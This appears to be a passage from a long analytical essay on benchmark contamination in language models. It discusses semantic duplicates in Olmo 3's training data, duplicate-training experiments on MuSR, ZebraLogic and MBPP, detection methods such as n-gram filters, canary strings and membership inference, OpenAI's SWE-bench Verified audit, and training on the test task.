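Training a model on some tasks can also make it better at others, which is the most serious objection to the fourth premise. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model on one of their benchmarks, its scores on others improved too, though most of these also tested mathematics.

The evidence is mixed on whether gains carry over to tasks less like the training data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that did well on mathematics, and found that the gains carried over to other areas in some models but not in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

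Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation in which reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each of the strategies it already has. In a simplified mathematical version, training leaves only the strategies that worked most widely on related training problems, and keeps their relative frequencies. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is then

P(valid strategy after training) = P₀(favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured)

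where P₀ is the probability before training.

Suppose that before training, a model would try algebra on a new problem 50% of the time, a systematic search 30% and a geometric argument 20%. Training then eliminates the geometric argument and keeps the other two in the same proportion. If only search works on this problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If only the geometric argument works, the chance of choosing it falls from 20% to zero. The model's score on the training problems would be the same whether training helped or hurt on the new one.

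The fourth premise is therefore false as a universal law. Some training on users' data probably improves models at unfamiliar work, and it might sometimes improve them more there than on familiar material. But the conclusion can rest on a weaker premise that the evidence supports much better, which is that the gain on familiar material is a poor guide to the gain on unfamiliar work.

### When familiar use is what matters

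A product manager at Cursor could accept all of this without concern, because most of her customers will ask for similar things next month. A model trained on their requests will probably serve them better, and a test made of new requests will measure how much better. She has no reason to subtract the benefit of that training from the score, because her customers get the benefit too.

Public benchmarks may be a worse guide for her. Jain complains that many concentrate on bug fixes or on puzzles such as finding the best chess move, which is not what developers ask Cursor's agents to do. Cursor says that CursorBench ranks models in an order closer to the one it gets from measurements on live users. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. A bank that commissioned one would want it to be good at the bank's code, even if it did worse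 on chess puzzles.

I think this objection is correct about how well the model will handle requests like those in its training data. Fresh user data are the right test of that, but requests from before the training cutoff could include items the model was trained on, and the score would then be too high even for the product manager's purposes.

A high score on returned data can't settle how capable a model is in new settings. When SpaceXAI, which had acquired Cursor, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the company's claim that the model outperformed comparable ones on engineering and knowledge work. A good result on fresh Cursor requests would support the claim about engineering, or at least the kind that Cursor's users do, but it would provide little support for the claim about knowledge work. Grok 4.5 may well be good at knowledge work too, since Cursor deliberately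 added research papers and STEM tasks to the training data, but showing that requires a different test.

The two questions become harder to separate as customers change what they ask for. According to Cursor's changelog, CursorBench began with edits, refactoring and bug fixes. Later versions added planning, code review and advanced tool use, and then long projects. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of familiar requests and 50% of new kinds. If 90% of requests are familiar, it succeeds on 77% overall. If the familiar share drops to 60%, it succeeds on 68%, even though the model is no worse.

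Saha and Choudhury (2025) argue in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* that memorisation is not good enough, even if a model does well on tasks of practical importance. Nobody knows the full range of problems a model will meet, so nobody can say where it will fail, and constantly memorising a changing world is impractical. Cursor's fast updates partly answer the second point, because a company that retrains every five hours can keep up with a good deal of change. They help less when a customer has a problem that no other user has had.

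Access to users' requests does not guarantee a high score, even on familiar tasks. At its best setting, Grok 4.7 scores 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 65.4%.

### What an exposed score leaves open

A model that has seen part of a test may still be able to solve the rest, just as a student who had last year's exam paper may also know the whole course. After such exposure, a high score is a poor reason to believe either that the model has the ability or that it lacks it.

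How much a score reveals about capability depends on e, the share of the test items a model has seen. If two models have the same e and the same accuracy m on seen items, the difference between their scores is (1 − e) times the difference between their accuracies g on new items. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of new items and a weak one solves 50%, so they are 30 points apart on an unseen test. If both have seen 80% of the items and get 95% of those right, they score 92% and 86%. On a test of 200 items, that 6-point gap could be due to chance.

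A low score is often more informative than a high one. If a model has trained on a test's items and still gets most of them wrong, unfamiliarity with the items cannot explain the low score, so lack of ability becomes a more likely explanation. A tester should still check whether the test itself is faulty before accepting that explanation.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. For certain tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original bug fix or details of the problem statement. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the models were bad at programming.

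OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An excellent programmer who had never seen the material might struggle to score much above 84%.

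In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. This gave it an unfair advantage over a model that had not seen the notes, and that model's failure would have been equally misleading about its programming ability.

Scoring software can understate capability too. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in a widely used harness that caused a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions to score only about 70%. If the bug rejected correct answers from a model at the same rate, a model that solved 80% of the problems would have scored about 56%.

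A commercial product can lose points in other ways too. A model that declines to answer a question gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. Aiyappa and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT's lower stance-detection scores in February 2023 might have come from OpenAI's efforts to make it less toxic and biased, which could have made its answers about a tweet's meaning more diplomatic. The product may also pass some questions to a smaller model, and a tester who doesn't notice will attribute the smaller model's mistakes to the larger one.

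## Copies and paraphrases of test items in training data

How much of a test appears in a model's training data depends on what counts as a copy. An exact duplicate is a training example that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for both in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data it trains on.

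One semantic duplicate found in training data matches an item from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The item asks for a function that flattens a nested list.

| | MBPP item | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." | Notes in the code say that the input may contain other lists and the output is one flat list |
| Method | Takes elements from the end, keeps unfinished lists on a pile, and reverses the result | Goes through the list from the start and calls itself on each inner list |
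| Result for [1, [2, [3, 4]], 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |

The two programs have little text in common, but a model that has learned to write one of them can solve the exercise.

The definition also covers training examples that pose a more general version of a test problem. In another MBPP item, the task is to find the most by which 0s outnumber 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its duplicate in the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run of numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

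Whether this second pair should count as contamination is debatable. The largest-sum problem is a standard exercise, and a student who saw how to apply it to binary strings would normally get credit for that. Such cases are common. CodeForces is a benchmark of programming competition problems, and about 63% of its duplicates had a different problem statement that called for the same algorithm, while about 25% were near-verbatim restatements or paraphrases in the same language. A high rate of semantic duplicates may therefore be partly due to a benchmark consisting of common exercises.

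### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data used to turn the base model into an assistant, Olmo 3 Instruct. The searched data came to about 260 gigabytes of text.

The researchers first used an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each test item and each training text, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are the two lists. For each test item, they took 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the item. They used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check the pairs that Flash flagged.

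Every MBPP item and 75.9% of the CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates.

False matches could also matter, since one is enough to count an item as duplicated. If the judge wrongly flagged a random 1% of pairs, 100 comparisons would produce at least one false match for 63% of items (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The MBPP result is fairly safe from this problem because the closest text alone was a duplicate for about 90% of items. The CodeForces result depends more on the judge, since the closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of items. The judge made no false matches on unrelated CodeForces pairs in a hand-labelled sample, but the sample had only 23 pairs of each type.

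Some matches would also have taught the model the wrong thing. One training example that the search matched to an MBPP item calculates the volume of a sphere in the programming language C, where dividing the whole number 4 by the whole number 3 gives 1. The function's answer is therefore a quarter too small.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact duplicates in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data, which contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The model's score rose from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage of training, where they found no copies of the puzzles, and then to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. They think that training on the puzzles probably caused the second increase. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

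### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of the items in one half, with worked reasoning generated by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on the original items from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a related benchmark that they had not trained it on.

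MuSR is a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. The researchers used only its murder mysteries, which software generated from facts about two suspects. They made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same facts, sometimes after changing details that did not affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they generated new wordings and new solutions.

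| Benchmark (control) | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
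| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, both types of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on the half of the mysteries the model had seen and on the half it had not. The model probably learned how to approach a MuSR mystery, perhaps by comparing the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, since memory of particular mysteries cannot explain an equal gain on unseen ones. The quality of the worked reasoning also mattered, as the model scored 4 to 5 points lower when GPT-4.1 mini supplied it instead of Claude.

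The results on ZebraLogic were different. Exact duplicates helped on both halves, though more on the seen one, while paraphrases made little difference. When the researchers combined all three kinds of change, accuracy fell by more than 8 points on both halves. They tentatively suggest that the training puzzles and Claude's reasoning had become too different from the test. The label "unseen" is also inaccurate here, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

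Training on exact duplicates of MBPP items mostly improved scores on those same items, as is usual with memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates improved scores about equally on the half of the items that had duplicates in the training data and on the unseen half. The gain on the unseen half was 7.2 points, but each half had only about 210 items and the standard errors were around 3.4 points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

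The results for MuSR and ZebraLogic look like shallow generalisation, because the gains reached unseen items while the control scores stayed flat. However, the controls were weak. TrueDetective also consists of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it, when random guessing would give about 24%. The model could have improved at detective stories in general and still found these too difficult. ARC-Challenge tests school science, so there was little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to improve the score.

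HumanEval was a much better control for MBPP, because both contain short Python problems and Olmo 3 could already solve many of them. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. The generalisation was therefore not shallow in the one case with a suitable control. One possible reason is that the new solutions taught Python well, since Claude had written a comment above almost every line.

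The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on texts that were close to the test items in the embedding search but not duplicates. Scores barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic. They conclude that similar topics are not enough to produce the gains. This comparison is less convincing for MuSR, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery, and even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

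### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A small training set would normally contain far less than half a benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. They found that about 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% by similarity were semantic duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 duplicates of any given test item per 10,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples. In the clean condition, none of these were duplicates of MuSR items. In the second condition, they replaced 500 of the examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and in the third, they used four exact duplicates of each instead. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

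| Base model | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. Exact duplicates raised it by a similar amount in the Qwen models but had no effect in Olmo 3. Exact duplicates also brought both Qwen models to at least 99% accuracy on the copied mysteries.

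The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. After five passes, semantic duplicates had made no difference to its accuracy on unseen mysteries. By the tenth pass, the accuracy of the model trained on clean data had dropped from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. The Qwen models had already gained from the duplicates by the fifth pass.

The rate may be too high for most benchmarks. MBPP has 257 test items, so 4 duplicates of each per 10,000 training examples would make up about 10% of the data, unless many examples duplicated several items. Elementary tasks like flattening a list may be that common, but competition problems are not, and the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment is therefore best read as an estimate of what would happen to a murder mystery benchmark if its items were as common as beginners' programming exercises. Items from a test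 that many people paste into a chatbot could become about that common, though nobody outside the developers knows how often this happens.

### Dose, length and temperature

Copies can also enter a model's data during pretraining, along with far more unrelated text. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text and between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions rather than multiple-choice answers. One copy contains about 1.4 million tokens. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy was 0.02% of its data and 100 copies were 2%.

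Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test problems scored hardly better on the test than models trained on none. With around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, even models trained on 316 copies solved almost none.

This is the opposite of the MuSR result, where training on some items improved results on other items just as much. The likely reason is that these models were too small to do competition mathematics at all, so they could only memorise the solutions. Olmo 3 and the Qwen models could already solve about half or more of the mysteries, and they had a stronger model's reasoning to learn from.

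A single copy did have an effect on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the amount of computation in training, R is the number of copies, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. With one copy, most of the models already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for clean data. Taken literally, this means that no amount of clean training could have matched one copy. But the estimate extrapolates from five small models, and with one copy the models still solved hardly any problems.

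Memorised solutions are also fragile because a model has to reproduce them token by token. If it has a 99% chance of choosing each correct token, it will reproduce a 100-token solution correctly 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

The chance per token is not constant in practice, since a model that is well into a familiar solution usually becomes surer of what comes next. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as roughly E + A·t^(−α), where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. The chance of finishing is exp(−the sum of these losses). There are three cases:

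- If E is clearly above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length, and a long solution is practically impossible.
- If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the sum still grows without limit, so the chance goes to zero more slowly.
- If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model has a real chance of reciting a solution of any length.

Scores also depend on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test items, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens.

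Schaeffer and colleagues suggest developing tests that detect contamination by raising the sampling temperature and looking for an unusually steep fall in score. Such a test could miss contamination in a larger model that remembers only the final answer and writes its own working, because the model would not need to recite anything long.

Further training weakened the effect of the copies. When the researchers continued pretraining on fresh text, uncontaminated models got better at predicting the MATH solutions and heavily contaminated ones got worse. The extra text began to do harm at 32 copies for a model with 34 million weights and at 1 copy for a model with 93 million. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also helped models trained on fewer than 10 copies and hurt those trained on more. In most cases tested, fine-tuned models got better at predicting solutions to altered problems.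 A contaminated model's test results can therefore get worse while it is learning mathematics, because it is also forgetting the copied solutions.

The largest of these models had 344 million weights, about a twentieth as many as Olmo 3 7B, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so the jump at around 100 copies does not establish a threshold for commercial models.

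### N-gram overlap

Developers usually look for test items in their training data by searching for shared text. A program cuts each test item into overlapping n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and removes any training example that contains enough of them. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases and found n-gram lengths between 10 and 20. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for similar meaning, and it gives no details.

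These filters miss nearly all semantic duplicates. When the researchers applied them to the pairs they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The instruction in the list-flattening item has only ten words, so a filter that looks for runs of 13 words could not match it on the instruction alone. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the pairs came from data that the Olmo team had already filtered, which may have removed the copies that are easiest to catch.

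The choice of search method can greatly change how much contamination a study finds. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open model for code. It looked for pairs of texts that shared at least 70% of their combined set of two-word sequences, and the matches were checked by hand. It found duplicates for 0.4% of MBPP, whereas the search of Olmo 3's data found them for 100%. The training data differed, but most of the gap is probably because *LessLeak-Bench* searched for similar text rather than similar tasks.

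Hand-checking was necessary because 72% of the pairs the program flagged were not duplicates. After removing these, Zhou and colleagues found average leakage of 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. Leakage was much higher in a few benchmarks, including QuixBugs, a set of 40 small buggy programs, all of them in the training data. On another benchmark, APPS, a StarCoder model's success rate was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the rest. Some of that difference may be because easier problems are more widely copied.

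Developers could filter training data by meaning, but this would also remove useful examples. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 89% of MBPP duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other pairs. If a developer applied it to 10,000 training examples, 4 of which duplicated a given test item, it would flag about 4 real duplicates and about 70 other examples. Narrowing the search with embeddings first would avoid most of these mistakes. But even a perfect filter would remove a lot of ordinary teaching material, such as every example of how to flatten a list.

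An n-gram match shows that the training data contained text from the test, or text very like it. It doesn't show that the model remembers the text or scored higher because of it. Finding no match rules out long verbatim copies in the data the developer searched, but not paraphrases, translations or the same problem in another programming language.

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data for test items. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard and found that none of their developers had disclosed the training data.

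Searching the web for test questions is a poor substitute for searching the training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from the academic test MMLU. They counted 13.8% as contaminated because the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-word sequences. This shows that those questions were available online, but not that any developer trained on them.

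### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends that developers apply this filter strictly and that benchmark makers also password-protect their files.

The code can also help outsiders check whether a model was trained on the files. They can ask the model to complete the code, or compare the probability it gives the real code with the probabilities it gives random codes in the same format. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model without web access has almost no chance of completing it by luck.

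If a model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, its training data almost certainly included a document containing the string, though that document might be an article about the benchmark with none of its questions. If the model can't reproduce it, the benchmark may still have been in the data, because models often fail to memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data. Canary strings are particularly unhelpful with indirect leakage, because someone who pastes a test question into ChatGPT is unlikely to paste the string too. Neither the developer's filter nor the outsider's check would then find the conversation.

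### Completing a partial item

Testers can also give a model part of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen the passage before. If the text is predictable, the model may have guessed it. For example, any competent biology student could fill in the last word of "photosynthesis takes place in the chloroplast" without having seen the sentence.

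Reddy and Karmakar used two versions of this method on six models from 2025 or earlier. They hid either a wrong answer to an MMLU question or a word in the question, and asked the model to supply what was missing. The models reproduced the wrong answer exactly in 14.2% of cases and the missing word in 47.4%. Counting partial matches to the wrong answers as well, they flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised.

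That figure is probably much too high. The researchers compared the models' success at guessing the missing word to a baseline of 0.002%, the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary. A language model would do far better than that on questions it had never seen, because predicting missing words is close to what it is trained to do. Reproducing wrong answers exactly is better evidence, but some wrong answers are predictable too, such as the fourth option when the other three are seasons.

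One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never gave an exact match in either version, yet partly matched 76.6% of the hidden answers. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a special form of memorisation. A formatting problem could also have caused it, for example if the model added an explanation to every answer. In another of their experiments, the same model scored only 29.2% on MMLU questions, while the others scored between 53% and 83%. This also suggests that the scoring program could not read its answers properly.

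A model may have trained on a test item even if it fails to complete it. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models memorised a text word for word only after repeated exposure. A semantic duplicate can also raise a score without exposing the model to the item's wording, as the MuSR experiment showed.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data from how the model responds to it. Most methods use the probabilities that the model gives to the text's tokens. A common measure is perplexity:

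perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token | preceding tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between eight equally likely tokens. The tester assumes that texts from the training data will have lower perplexity than others, and chooses a threshold below which a text counts as seen. Another version looks only at the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain more surprises.

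Fu and colleagues tested this on open models whose training data they knew. They measured how often each method rated a text from the training data as more likely to have been seen than an unseen text from the same source. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On pretraining data, the average across methods ranged from 49.0% in the weakest source they report to 53.3% in the strongest. For one model, the texts it had trained on even had a slightly higher average perplexity than the unseen texts.

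The methods worked better on some fine-tuning data. Perplexity identified the seen text in 99.4% of comparisons on one medical dataset, but in only about 59% on another. This is somewhat encouraging for detecting user conversations, since developers may use them in fine-tuning, but a tester would first need to know that the method works on that kind of data.

A text may also have low perplexity only because it is easy to predict. Fu and colleagues compared texts the model was trained on from one subject area with texts it was not trained on from another, and found that the results mostly reflected which area was easier to predict. Similarly, if a tester compares an old benchmark with new questions she wrote in a more unusual style, the old questions will have lower perplexity even if the model was trained on neither set.

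Positive and negative results from these methods are both weak evidence about whether a test item was in the pretraining data. The methods also require token probabilities, which a chat window does not provide.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 combined several kinds of evidence. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to solve the problem. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. The original fix is public, so a developer that trains on open-source code can easily include it in the training data by accident.

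OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. To look more widely, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, original fix and hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it knew, and could change its approach after each turn. Another model judged how much new information each response contained. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the details away to the other model, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

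The published examples of recalled material differ in strength.

In the clearest case, Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than a task ID and reproduced the problem report and a fix to the way the web framework Django checks usernames, including the exact line numbers. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two patterns so that a username could no longer end in a line break. The model is very unlikely to have worked all this out from the ID.

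GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence about a database query that Django should not make when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and reproduced the code of the original fix. A good programmer could have guessed much of this from the hint, but the original fix also checked for a missing password, which was not in the hint.

Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy and the comment above them. The original fix had deleted these lines, so they were in the public code before the fix. GPT-5's question had already included a description of the kind of behaviour the fix removed. The example is strong evidence that Claude's training data included Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it included the fix or the benchmark.

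OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the audit does not estimate e, the share of items seen. Zhou and colleagues had found copies of material from 53 of the tasks, or 10.6%, in the older StarCoder data. A newer model trained on more code could easily have seen more.

### Contamination and faulty tests

OpenAI also found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. Unlike contamination, these faults would exist even if no model had trained on the benchmark. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in unimportant ways. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things not in the task description, and 5.1% had other faults.

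One narrow test concerned Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests tried to load a new function by the name the original programmer had given it, `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different one would fail. One test that was too wide came from the mathematics library SymPy. The original change fixed three problems, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

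Faulty tests lower models' scores, but a model that saw the original fixes in training may pass some of them anyway. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks are impossible to pass without having seen the fix, and two models can each solve 90% of the other 420. Both solve 378 tasks, for a score of 75.6%. If one of them has also memorized enough of the fixes to pass 31 of the 80, its score rises to 81.8%, even though it is no better at programming.

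This 6.2-point gap is about as large as the rise in the best published score over the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The similarity doesn't show that contamination caused the rise, because OpenAI did not say how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some by guessing a function name correctly.

Repairing the tests would remove the gap in this example, because both models could then solve the 80 tasks by ordinary programming. A model could still gain an advantage on fair tasks by remembering their fixes. New tasks would remove that advantage but could also have faulty tests. OpenAI initially recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

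## Training on the same kind of task as the test

Even a test with new items and fair scoring can favour a model that has practised the same kind of task. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of bug reports from Python projects, and none of those reports appear in SWE-bench. The model learns how people word such reports and what a finished fix looks like. It will probably do better on new bug reports than a rival that is just as good at programming but has had less of this practice. Someone who searched its training data for the test items or semantic duplicates might find nothing.

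In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the kind of task a test contains to choose training data, without using the test's own items. Some developers describe doing this in their technical reports. The pretraining data for Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data, which developers usually add at a later stage. The developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by trying different mixtures and comparing benchmark scores.

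Training on the test task isn't cheating. People want models that answer questions, and a model that has only learned to continue web pages is not very good at that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also doubt that anyone could detect or forbid the practice. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained that way were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to see it as excellent preparation.

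In a training loop, a developer can train on the test task without meaning to, simply by training on its users' requests.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these practices around then.

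Newer models often had more computation in pretraining, which raises scores by itself. The researchers estimated each model's computation C as 6 × weights × training tokens and then fitted a regression:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here, A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The max term keeps the prediction at the guessing level until log C reaches a threshold c, then raises it linearly with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same amount of computation.

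In the regression, newer models scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same pretraining compute. If it predicted 50% on MMLU for an older model, it would predict about 57% for a newer one.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some had scored no better than guessing before it. The gaps also closed when the researchers repeated the experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

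They also produced the gap on purpose by fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger older models on the task data and comparing the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups again removed that lead too.

These experiments make it likely that practice accounts for most of the newer models' lead at equal computation. Developers also made progress in other ways. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with a similar amount of pretraining computation, because it had trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. It has about a ninth as many weights, so it takes much less computation to run.

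The GSM8K result can also be interpreted another way. A model trained on 600,000 mathematical examples probably learns some mathematics as well as the format of the test, so equal scores after that training don't show that the models were equally good before it. The newer models may really have been better at word problems, and the older ones may have caught up by learning the same things.

### The same questions in two formats

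The evidence is clearer where the researchers changed only the format of a test. ARC Challenge contains school science questions and HellaSwag tests common sense. Each question has four possible answers. In the standard procedure, called cloze evaluation, a program separately measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists all four answers with letters, and the model has to pick a letter.

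For example, after a question about which gas plants absorb, a model might assign a much higher probability to "carbon dioxide" than to "helium". It has learned the answer, but it could still choose the wrong letter if its training data contained few multiple-choice questions. Small models are often strongly biased toward answering A.

The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal computation, in percentage points.

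| Test | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARC Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU Pro, ten choices | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

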